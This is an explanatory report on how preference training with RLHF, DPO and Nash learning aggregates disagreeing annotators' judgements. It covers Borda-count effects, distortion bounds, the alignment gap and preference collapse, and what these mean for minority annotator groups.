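# Distributional reward models and fairness to minority annotator groups in preference training

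## How annotators' judgements become a training signal

A pre-trained language model has learned only to continue documents. Developers turn it into an assistant partly through preference training, in which they show paid annotators pairs of responses, record which response each annotator prefers, and adjust the model to produce more of what annotators liked. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

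Annotators often disagree, and on many prompts no fact settles who is right. For example, someone who asks whether a universal basic income would help the economy may want a verdict, or may want both sides laid out. The standard procedure still trains one model on everybody's judgements, and researchers have asked whether that model works poorly for people whose judgements are rare in the training data. As remedies, they have proposed distributional reward models, which predict the spread of judgements about a response instead of a single score, and fairness-weighted objectives, which give extra weight to whichever group the model currently works worst for. Both change particular steps of the training pipeline.

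### From a comparison to a policy

An annotator first reads a prompt and two responses, usually sampled from a language model, and marks the better response. Some developers instead ask for a ranking of several responses and break it into pairs, so a ranking of four yields six comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) represents the resulting dataset as a list of triples. Each triple contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the annotator's identity or how strongly they preferred the response.

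Developers then fit a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Annotators supplied choices and no scores, so fitting needs an assumption that connects the two. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

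Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding ten points to every reward leaves the probability unchanged. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1.39 gives 80%, because exp(1.39) is about 4, which makes the odds four to one.

Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise the log loss, which for each comparison is

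loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response)

Suppose 80 of 100 annotators prefer A. With a reward difference of 1.39, each of the 80 adds 0.22 to the loss and each of the 20 dissenters adds 1.61, for an average of 0.50. Widening the difference to 3 makes the 80 cheaper, at 0.05 each, but the dissenters now cost 3.05 each and the average climbs to 0.65. With only these two responses in play, the loss is lowest exactly where the predicted probability equals the vote share, the fraction of annotators who prefer A. (With more responses, one score per response can no longer match every vote share, and the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the others.)

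When 80 of 100 annotators prefer the same response, the split can have two causes. All 100 may value the same thing and 20 of them misjudged, which is the usual reading of the Bradley–Terry model, or those 20 may reliably want something else. The fitted reward is the same in both cases, and the triples contain no information that distinguishes them.

The last step trains the policy, which is the language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses. Training raises the average reward of the policy's responses and subtracts a KL penalty, a term that grows as the policy drifts from a fixed reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage:

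maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of this coefficient; in this report, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. If nothing else constrains the policy, the best solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

The size of β strongly affects how often the trained policy gives the response dissenters prefer. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and the reward difference is 1.39, as above, then with β equal to 1 the trained policy produces A 80% of the time, the same as the vote share. With β equal to 0.1, the odds in favour of A are about a million to one. So a reward model that accurately captured the 20% can still lead to a policy that almost never gives the response they preferred. Halpern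 and colleagues make the general point that small aggregation errors in the reward can grow large once a policy optimises hard against it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It takes the same formula for the best policy and solves for the reward. The reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and under the reference policy, plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so a developer can put the scaled log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the rewards and train the language model directly on the triples. The pooled judgements still enter through the Bradley–Terry loss, so the question of whose judgements count remains.

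### Where disagreement can disappear

Disagreement can be lost before the reward model is trained. If a developer shows each comparison to only one annotator, nobody can later see whether a second would have chosen differently. Developers may still do this because a fixed budget then covers more prompts. If annotators receive items at random, a group that makes up a fifth of them still supplies about a fifth of the verdicts, and the reward model can learn roughly that share over many similar prompts. But the developer cannot distinguish an item that divides annotators from one that nearly all would judge the same way but a careless annotator misjudged.

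Other developers collect several judgements per item and keep only the majority label, which is harsher on minority groups. Splits of 80 to 20 and 51 to 49 both enter the dataset as "A is better", and a group that provides 20% of the judgements but is outvoted on every item contributes none of the labels. Removing the dissenting labels also changes the fitted rewards, because the log loss then keeps falling as the gap between the rewards for A and B widens. Only the limits of the model or the training run stop the gap from growing. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment deployments deliberately keep only the majority label, treating the split as noise.

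Developers usually fit a single reward model to all annotators' judgements, even when they have kept a record of who made each one. This pooled reward model loses the link between a judgement and the person who made it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model as input. They give the example of a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users, mostly from high-income families, prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Income is the hidden context here, because it affects every judgement but the reward model receives only prompts and responses. Training on the pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students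 who depend on the grant.

A model can also match annotators' pooled judgements exactly while being wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equal-sized groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the correct overall rate of 50%. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that this error is possible, but it means evaluators cannot infer a model's accuracy for any group from its accuracy on the pooled judgements.

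### Annotator groups and minority groups

An annotator group is a set of annotators who share a recorded trait or a pattern of judgements. Age, country and income are traits a developer might record. A pattern of judgements needs no such record. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI system should behave and found that some wanted it to seem human while others rejected exactly that. Annotators who split along this line would form two groups even if their ages and passports were all alike. (Wu and Bodhwani's "subgroup" is a narrower notion, defined by social or demographic attributes alone.)

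A minority group is one that supplies a small share of the training judgements, so a group that makes up half of the annotators but does a twentieth of the labelling counts as a minority. A group's share of the general population does not determine whether it is a minority, because annotators are seldom a representative sample of any population. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that developers have often drawn them from crowdworkers, technology workers and university students.

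A group's size is separate from its social standing. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example are both a minority and disadvantaged, but if the chatbot had served mainly low-income students, the minority would have been wealthy students, who are not socially disadvantaged. A disadvantaged group can also supply most of the labels, as could happen if a developer hires mainly low-paid workers. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on how many judgements favour each response, regardless of the annotators' social standing. Evidence that pooling judgements harms small groups therefore does not show that it harms disadvantaged ones, and a method that protects small groups may not help disadvantaged ones.

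### What developers disclose

There is little public information about who does the annotating. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure indicators for their flagship models of about May 2025. Three indicators directly concern annotators: where new human-generated data comes from, what instructions its producers receive, and how they are paid, located and protected. They belong to a set of 12 on data acquisition, which also covers web crawling and licensed data. Companies earned an average of 31% of the points in that set. IBM earned all of them, AI21 Labs 92%, Google and Meta 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8%, and xAI, Mistral and Midjourney none. For OpenAI's model o3, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of the company files behind the index, lists the instructions to annotators as "Not disclosed" and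 gives a score of zero for labour practices.

None of the 100 indicators covers what a company does when its annotators disagree. A developer could get a perfect score without disclosing whether it uses one annotator per item, takes a majority label or keeps every judgement. The scores are also based on models that now have successors, so they can't establish what Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers have published in 2026.

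For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States and all able to read English. Each person ranked four candidate responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which ideal behaviour might be subjective, and explained their choice. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that model about 80% of the time on average, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

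OpenAI then drafted amendments from preferences that the crowd shared, and adopted some after internal review. It left disagreement among the participants to future research, conceding that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone". The exercise revised a policy document and produced one set of defaults. It leaves open who labels OpenAI's ordinary training comparisons and what happens when those labels conflict.

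In January 2026, an OpenAI team returned to the same participants' answers and released about 15,000 criteria for judging responses to 986 prompts in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Some criteria were written in advance and others by participants, who rated how much each one mattered. The full version keeps criteria that contradict one another, while a distilled version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen for their high average ratings. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes a request for relevant Islamic context and another to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The distilled list omits both and includes a request for a neutral, culturally sensitive tone.

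Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the distilled version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among those surveyed. They also found that the two versions predict the crowd's combined ranking of new responses about equally well, ordering 75% and 76% of pairs correctly. But a criterion that matters to few people barely moves a combined ranking, so this result offers limited reassurance to anyone outside the dominant perspective. They offer the dataset as a tool for research and diagnosis, and do not report training a released model on it.

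Human comparisons are no longer the only source of the training signal. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model uses written principles to compare responses, and its judgements take the place of an annotator's. OpenAI's Model Spec has a related role. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Developers also use programs to determine rewards, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

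Companies have not disclosed how far these have displaced human comparisons. Wan and colleagues found that only about half of the companies in their index disclosed their training stages and the objective of each, fewer than in earlier years. Neither the index nor OpenAI's documents give the share of the training signal that comes from people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale still describe most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF.

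The substitutes for annotators affect disagreement less than one might expect. Somebody has to choose the written principles, and Halpern and colleagues observe that this choice is itself an aggregation of preferences at a higher level. Human judgements also influence the AI judge. OpenAI cautions that the model it used to apply the Model Spec had earlier trained on data related to human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the Spec. Checkable rewards remove the annotator only where a program can check the answer, and no such program exists for the contested prompts, on which a minority group has most to lose.

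Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, writing in June 2026, state that methods from social choice theory and pluralistic alignment, which aim to respect plural preferences, "have not yet been applied to broadly available models". OpenAI's documents mostly support this. The collective alignment exercise comes closest to a counterexample, since it fed public input into the rules for widely used models, but OpenAI acted on what participants had in common. OpenAI also points to personalisation, which lets users depart from the defaults but doesn't change how those defaults are set. For other developers, the claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that providers reveal little about their training, so a company could already be fitting a distributional reward model without outsiders knowing.

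## What a single reward model maximises when annotators disagree

A pooled reward model gives each response one score, so when annotators disagree, fitting the model settles the disagreement by some rule. That rule follows from the Bradley–Terry loss and the comparisons developers happen to collect, and they seldom choose it deliberately.

Majority preference, expected utility and the Borda count are easy to confuse. Under majority preference, one response ranks above another if more than half of the annotators prefer it. Expected utility is the average of how good a response is for each annotator, so it reflects the strength of preferences as well as their direction. The Borda count of a response is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over the other responses. The three rules agree if all annotators rank the responses identically, but any two can conflict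 when annotators disagree.

### Votes and strength of preference

Some invented numbers show what goes wrong in the Pell Grant example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, where a college-admissions chatbot learns to mention student aid less. Suppose 80% of users value grant information at 0.4 and other content at 0.5, while the remaining 20% value grant information at 1.0 and other content at 0. The expected utilities are

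- grant information: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.52
- other content: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40

Grant information is better on average, but it loses the vote 80 to 20. With only two responses, the Borda count is the vote share, so it also ranks the other content higher. The fitted reward is higher for the other content too, by 1.39 points, the gap that an 80–20 split produces. When the other content is chosen, each high-income user gains 0.1 and each low-income user loses 1.0.

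The company could have asked users to score each response from 0 to 1 and fitted the reward model to the scores by least squares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this method recovers expected utility whatever the hidden context, so here it would return 0.52 and 0.40. But it requires one user's 0.4 to mean the same as another's. Comparisons avoid that problem because users only choose the better response, but then the company doesn't learn how much better it is.

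### Why pooled fitting follows the Borda count

With three or more responses, the Borda count can also conflict with majority preference. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, and 40% rank them b, c, a. Response a beats b by 60 to 40 and c by 60 to 40, so it wins every head-to-head vote. Response b loses to a, but everyone prefers it to c. The Borda counts are

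- a: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- b: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- c: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda counts, so it puts b first. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

The proof considers the point where the loss is lowest. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted chance of winning every comparison it appears in, so at this point its predicted chances against all opponents must add up to the same total as its actual vote shares. The fitted model therefore matches each response's average win rate exactly, but it need not match the vote in any single comparison. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted average, the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

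Solving these conditions for the three responses gives b a reward about 0.3 higher than a, and the following predictions:

| Comparison | Actual vote share | Predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| b over a | 40% | 58% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

The predicted and actual vote shares for b both add up to 140%, but the model is wrong about which of a and b most annotators prefer. Policy training then magnifies the error. If the reference policy produces a and b equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy produces b about 21 times as often as a.

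This result benefits the minority, the 40% who rank response b first and a last. It fits Halpern and colleagues' description of the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majority support. It also means that pooled training is not simply majority rule, though critics sometimes assume it is.

If a developer keeps only the majority label for each comparison, the reward model comes much closer to majority rule. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Response a wins two, b one and c none, so a comes first. Discarding the minority labels, which looks like routine noise removal, therefore replaces the compromise with the majority's favourite.

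Annotators could cause the same change themselves. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer c to b, b's Borda count would fall to 0.4 and c's would rise to 0.5, leaving a in front at 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count generally gives people an incentive to misreport in this way. They don't test whether annotators do so, and paid annotators may have little reason to care which response wins.

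### When the Borda count agrees with expected utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled fitting ranks responses by expected utility if annotators' deviations from each response's average utility meet three conditions. The deviations are independent from one response to the next, they follow the same distribution for every response, and small differences between them are possible. Careless mistakes of about the same size on every response would satisfy these conditions.

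Differences between annotator groups usually aren't independent and identically distributed. In the college case, the deviations for grant information are −0.12 for the 80% and +0.48 for the 20%, while for other content they are +0.10 and −0.40. The two distributions differ, and the deviations aren't independent, since every student who values the grant information more than average values the other content less than average. A group that shares a need or a conviction tends to produce this pattern.

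A response with lower expected utility can also have the highest Borda count even when a majority prefers the response with higher expected utility in every pair. In a three-response example from the same paper, 60% of annotators value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the others, and c is worth 2 to everyone. The 10% who value b at 1 are among the 40% who value a at 0. The expected utilities of a, b and c are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities prefer a to b, a to c, and b to c. But b has the highest Borda count, because 90% of annotators prefer it to c, while only 60% prefer a to c.

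The Borda count depends on ranks. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it is equivalent to replacing each annotator's utility for a response with the response's percentile in that annotator's ranking, then averaging. Someone who slightly prefers a response to all the others contributes as much as someone who depends on it. If utilities are roughly normally distributed, very high and very low ones count for less than they would in an average of the utilities themselves.

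This hurts a small group with a lot at stake, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the group at risk is small. In it, 90% of annotators value one response at 0.5 and another at 1. The other 10% also value the first at 0.5, but find the second offensive and value it at −10. The average reward is 0.5 for the first response and −0.1 for the second, yet the second has the higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues' description of the Borda winner as a response to which no group strongly objects therefore describes only a tendency, which can fail when no third response is available as a compromise.

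Another of their examples, about summaries, shows the opposite problem. One third of annotators strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but medium ones have the highest Borda count, so pooled training would favour the medium length, which nobody strongly wants.

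Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem in a simulation. Each response was a number between 0 and 1, equal to its expected utility. The simulated annotators all agreed on responses below 0.8, but from 0.8 upwards half of them valued a response at twice its number and half at zero. The rewards learned by ordinary preference training closely followed the Borda count, so they differed from expected utility on the responses that divided the annotators.

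### Which responses enter the comparisons

A response's expected utility doesn't depend on the alternatives shown beside it, but its Borda count does. In the example with rankings a, b, c and b, c, a, response b owes its lead to its unanimous wins over c. If c makes up less than a fifth of the responses that a developer draws for comparison, a overtakes b, although no annotator has changed their mind. (This counts a response drawn against itself as a tie, as the theorem does.)

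Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the effect is even more delicate. Two equally large groups have these rewards:

| Response | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The second response has the highest average, and pooled training ranks it above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses. At 4%, pooled training ranks the first above the second. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons.

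Shirali and colleagues tested how often this might matter on 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answer options as competing responses. They estimated how much each group of respondents favoured each option, then varied how often the options would be compared with each other. The Borda ranking could change on 306 questions (20%), and the top option could change on 136. For half of the 306 questions, shifting less than a quarter of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough to change the ranking.

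In one survey question, 5,101 people rated how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With groups defined by political leaning, the Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only each group's second or third preference. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. The survey answers were real, but the head-to-head votes came from a statistical model of people's choices. The surveys therefore suggest that real disagreement often takes a form that makes the Borda count unstable, but they don't show how often this affects trained language models.

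This dependence is hard to avoid with language models, because developers usually sample the responses from a model. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a sample may contain many paraphrases of one answer. Ten versions of c would give b ten easy wins. Weighting each response by how different it is from the others can reduce the problem, but somebody has to decide which differences count.

The Borda theorem also assumes that the fitted reward for each response can take any value. Real reward models compute all scores with shared parameters, so changing the score of one response changes others too. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, this can reverse even a unanimous preference, because misranking that pair improves the fit to more influential comparisons. The theorem is therefore best read as describing what pooled training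 tends towards with plentiful data and a flexible model.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

In general, no replacement for the Bradley–Terry loss can recover expected utility from the same data. Suppose the 20% in the college case valued grant information at 0.5 and other content at 0.4, and the 80% felt as before. Grant information would then average 0.42 and other content 0.48, so leaving out grant information would be the better choice. This population and the original one would both vote 80 to 20, so no method can give the right answer for both from their comparisons.

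Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result with a similar pair of populations, assuming that annotators always choose the response they value more. Real annotators are less consistent, and their inconsistency carries some information, because people who barely care change their choices from one occasion to the next much more often than people with a lot at stake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate at which one person chooses A over B shows how strongly they prefer it.

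Pooling the judgements mixes these rates together. Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking by average reward cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons under any continuous model of choice. In one proof, they take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by a large number, and add enough indifferent people to keep the average the same. As the multiplier grows, almost every judgement comes from an indifferent person, so the vote shares approach 50–50. The data then look the same whichever response has the higher average reward. Knowing which judgements came from the same annotator can remove some of this ambiguity.

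### How much average utility can be lost

If expected utility can't be recovered exactly, it still matters how far short a training method can fall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a ratio they call distortion:

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

Distortion measures the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the policy is always as good as possible on average, and a distortion of 3 means some population gets only a third of what it could have had.

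Gölz and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each annotator follows their own Bradley–Terry model, which multiplies the difference in utility by a number η. This number sets how reliably annotators choose the response they value more. The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient. With the paper's illustrative value of 4.6, an annotator comparing their best possible response with their worst would pick the worst 1% of the time.

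This inconsistency can help a minority with strong preferences. With η at 4.6, the high-income students in the original college case, who see a difference of only 0.1, choose other content just 61% of the time, while the low-income students choose grant information 99% of the time. Grant information wins by about 51 to 49, and pooled training gets the right answer. With η at 10, the high-income students are more consistent and grant information loses again, with about 41% of the vote. As annotators approach perfect consistency, the vote returns to 80–20.

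No method can remove distortion entirely. If each annotator supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst case is at least

D = (η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

For η = 4.6, this is about 2.34. When η is large, D grows roughly in proportion to it, so the unavoidable worst-case loss increases as annotators become more consistent.

The population behind this bound contains a small group with strong preferences. For example, suppose about 10% of annotators value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.05. With η at 4.6, these numbers can be adjusted so that every comparison splits evenly. The special response has an average utility of about 0.104 and each of the others about 0.045, but the votes don't show which response is special. A method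 can only guess, and with many responses it will almost always guess wrong, which lowers average utility and leaves the minority with a response they value at 0.

Gölz and colleagues then compare standard training, by RLHF or DPO, with a method called Nash learning from human feedback. Their bounds for a large number of comparisons are:

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference policy | With a limit |
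|---|---|---|
| Standard training (RLHF or DPO) | At most D², and at least about η when η is large | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning | D | D |

With no limit on distance from the reference model, standard training chooses the response with the highest Borda count. At η = 4.6, the guarantee for standard training is D², or about 5.5, compared with 2.34 for Nash learning.

The exponential case arises when the responses in the comparisons differ from those the policy can realistically produce. Suppose nearly every comparison is against a response c, which 95% of annotators value at 1. The same 95% value a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 5% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Both a and b usually lose to c, but b wins slightly more often, about 6% of the time compared with 5% for a, because its few supporters choose it so consistently. So b receives a higher reward than a.

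If the reference policy hardly ever produces c, and the trained policy must stay close to it, only a and b are realistic options. Training then favours b, with an average utility of 0.05, over a, with about 0.21. The 5% get their favourite and everyone else is worse off than with a, so this kind of error can favour a minority as well as harm one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy, which is closer to how many developers collect data.

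### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning replaces the reward for each response with a model that predicts, for any two responses, what share of annotators would prefer one to the other. Two policies then play a game in which each produces a response and the one that more annotators prefer scores higher. Training searches for an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat on average. The version with a KL penalty keeps both policies near the reference policy.

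A single set of scores cannot represent majority preferences that form a cycle. If three equally large groups rank three responses a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, then two thirds of annotators prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. The Nash policy produces each response a third of the time, so every group sometimes gets its favourite.

Without a cycle, Nash learning may give a minority nothing. Halpern and colleagues note that if one response wins every head-to-head vote, the unpenalised Nash policy always produces it. In the example where 60% rank the responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a, Nash learning would choose a, which the 40% like least, whereas standard training would have chosen b, their favourite.

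This can happen even when the Nash policy achieves the highest possible average utility. Suppose the 60% value a, b and c at 1, 0.3 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0.3. Response a has an average utility of 0.60 and b has 0.58. With η at 4.6, a still wins every head-to-head vote, so Nash learning produces the response with the highest average utility, and its distortion for this population is 1. The majority gets 1 and the minority gets 0. Choosing b would lower the average utility by only 0.02 and give the majority 0.3 and the minority 1.

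Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for a population that disagrees. Even whether it is necessary is debatable, since someone who cares mainly about the worst-off group might accept a lower average. A better bound on distortion is evidence that a method uses comparisons efficiently. Checking whether the method neglects a minority requires a separate measure, such as the alignment gap, which compares what a group gets with the best it could have had.

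### The case for the average reward

Shirali and colleagues nevertheless argue, partly on mathematical grounds, that a single policy should aim for the average reward across groups. In the Bradley–Terry model, only reward differences matter, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change its predicted choices. If a rule for combining the groups' rewards ranks responses differently after such a change, its ranking depends on a constant that the data cannot determine.

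Maximising the reward of the worst-off group fails this test. Suppose group A values two responses at 1 and 2, and group B values them at 3 and 0. The lowest reward is 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, so the rule picks the first. Now add 10 to both of group B's rewards. The lowest rewards become 1 and 2, so the rule picks the second. The sum of the rewards is higher for the first response in both cases, at 4 versus 2 before the change and 14 versus 12 after it.

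Shirali and colleagues prove that only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus an optional constant, passes the test in general. Multiplying the groups' rewards together, a rule known as Nash welfare and distinct from Nash learning, fails as well. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The rule scores a response using only the groups' rewards for that response.
- Each group's comparisons fix its reward differences, leaving just one unknown constant per group and prompt.
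- There are enough possible responses for rewards to take any value within some range.
- The rule is reasonably well behaved, for example continuous.

Dropping the first assumption allows other rules. As Shirali and colleagues acknowledge, the Borda count ranks responses consistently whatever constants are added, because it also uses the rewards of the other responses. A developer could likewise measure each group's reward from a fixed starting point, such as its reward under the reference policy. The unknown constants would cancel, and the developer could meaningfully compare how much each group had gained to find which gained least. So the theorem rules out applying a max-min objective to raw rewards, but not giving priority to the worst-off group. The developer would still have to justify the starting point, since a different one could change which group counts as worst off.

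The theorem doesn't require equal weights either. In the example where a averages 0.60 and b 0.58, weighting the two groups equally instead of by size would put b ahead, by 0.65 to 0.50. Shirali and colleagues regard equal weight per person as the natural default, but call the choice a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Strength of preference is also hard to compare across groups, because Bradley–Terry rewards have no unit apart from consistency of choice. If one group's annotators are tired or badly instructed, their choices will be less consistent and their fitted reward differences smaller, so they will have less influence on the average even if their preferences are just as strong. The average reward is therefore fair only to the extent that consistency measures strength of preference equally well in every group.

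Training toward the average also requires knowing who gave which judgement. Shirali and colleagues describe a method that collects a judgement from every group on each pair and keeps only the pairs on which all groups agree. This works because the groups choose independently under the Bradley–Terry model, so the odds of all groups choosing A rather than all choosing B are the product of each group's odds. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the groups' reward differences.

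One test of the method used a reward model built from Llama-3-8B and three types of simulated annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. With ordinary pooled training, the model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward. With training on unanimous pairs, it ranked 93.9% in that order. The gap is modest, although length is much simpler than the questions that divide real annotators.

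Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss of this general kind that trains the policy directly and reliably reaches the average-reward optimum must discard every disagreement. This wastes data and is an odd way to respect differing preferences. They suggest instead fitting a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more compute and storage. It also needs enough judgements from each group to fit that group's model well, and a minority group by definition supplies few.

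## What it means for a minority group to be neglected

A policy can maximize average utility and still give a minority group nothing it values, as Nash learning did in one of the examples above. Researchers describe several outcomes as neglect, and a group can suffer one without the others.

Prediction accuracy is the simplest measure of neglect to check. An evaluator takes the comparisons a group judged and counts how often the reward model gives the higher reward to the response the group preferred. A minority is neglected in this sense if the reward model predicts its judgements less accurately than the majority's.

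The alignment gap concerns the policy instead. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, define it as the difference between the best result that any policy could achieve for a group and the result that the trained policy achieves. They measure both with the group's own reward, after subtracting the KL penalty:

alignment gap = net reward of the group's best policy − net reward of the trained policy

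Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its gap, so comparing gaps across groups avoids the problem Shirali and colleagues found with comparing raw rewards. Each group's gap still depends on how consistently its annotators choose.

A group's output share is the probability that the policy produces a response the group prefers. By this measure, a group is neglected if its share falls to nearly zero.

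Suppose 20% of annotators value response B at 0.55 and response A at 0.50, while everyone else prefers A. If a policy always produces A, B's share of outputs is zero, but each annotator in this minority loses only 0.05. If they valued B at 1 and A at 0, B's share would still be zero, but each would lose 20 times as much. Prediction errors can also be harmless to a group, for example when a reward model misranks two poor responses that the policy never produces.

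### How preferred responses disappear

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a formula for the output share when there are two responses. Under the policy that best satisfies the standard training objective, each response's probability is proportional to

probability under the reference policy × (vote share)^(1/β)

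If the reference policy produces both responses equally often, the trained policy's odds of producing one over the other are the odds of the vote raised to the power 1/β. In the earlier 80–20 example, the vote's odds were 4 to 1 and β was 0.1, so the trained policy's odds were 4^10 (1,048,576), or about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, and values below 0.1 would make the odds more extreme.

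The effect depends heavily on how close the vote is. With the same uniform reference policy, the formula gives these output shares for the less popular response:

| Vote | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 49% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 60–40 | 40% | 1.7% | Practically 0 |
| 80–20 | 20% | 0.0001% | Practically 0 |

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with an example of a near tie, with no KL penalty, in which the slightly larger group gets its response every time. If a KL penalty with β = 0.1 is added, the smaller side of a 51–49 vote still gets its response 40% of the time.

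The value of β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model's reward scale, so a developer who rescales rewards before policy training would get different numbers from the same β.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a policy virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper concentrates on a different cause, the reference policy. Its main analysis sets β to 1, so training doesn't exaggerate the vote, but the final odds are still the vote's odds multiplied by the reference policy's odds. If the reference policy produces A 99% of the time, an 80–20 vote for A leads to odds of 396 to 1 in favor of A. A lopsided reference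 policy can also override the majority. If it produces B 99% of the time, the same vote leaves A with only 4% of the output.

This happens even if the reward model represents annotators' preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL penalty with others from the same family, called f-divergences, doesn't fix the problem. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the objective still pulls the policy toward the same lopsided result.

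To test whether reference policies are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small language models. The language model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect length is part of the reason. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks rapidly as the text gets longer.

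If length explains the result, the experiment shows less about minority views than it seems to. A particular 200-word statement of an opinion is far less probable than a particular 20-word one, but there are also many more ways to express the opinion in 200 words. A minority needs the policy to express its view often enough, in any wording, and comparing the probabilities of two individual texts doesn't measure how often the policy does so.

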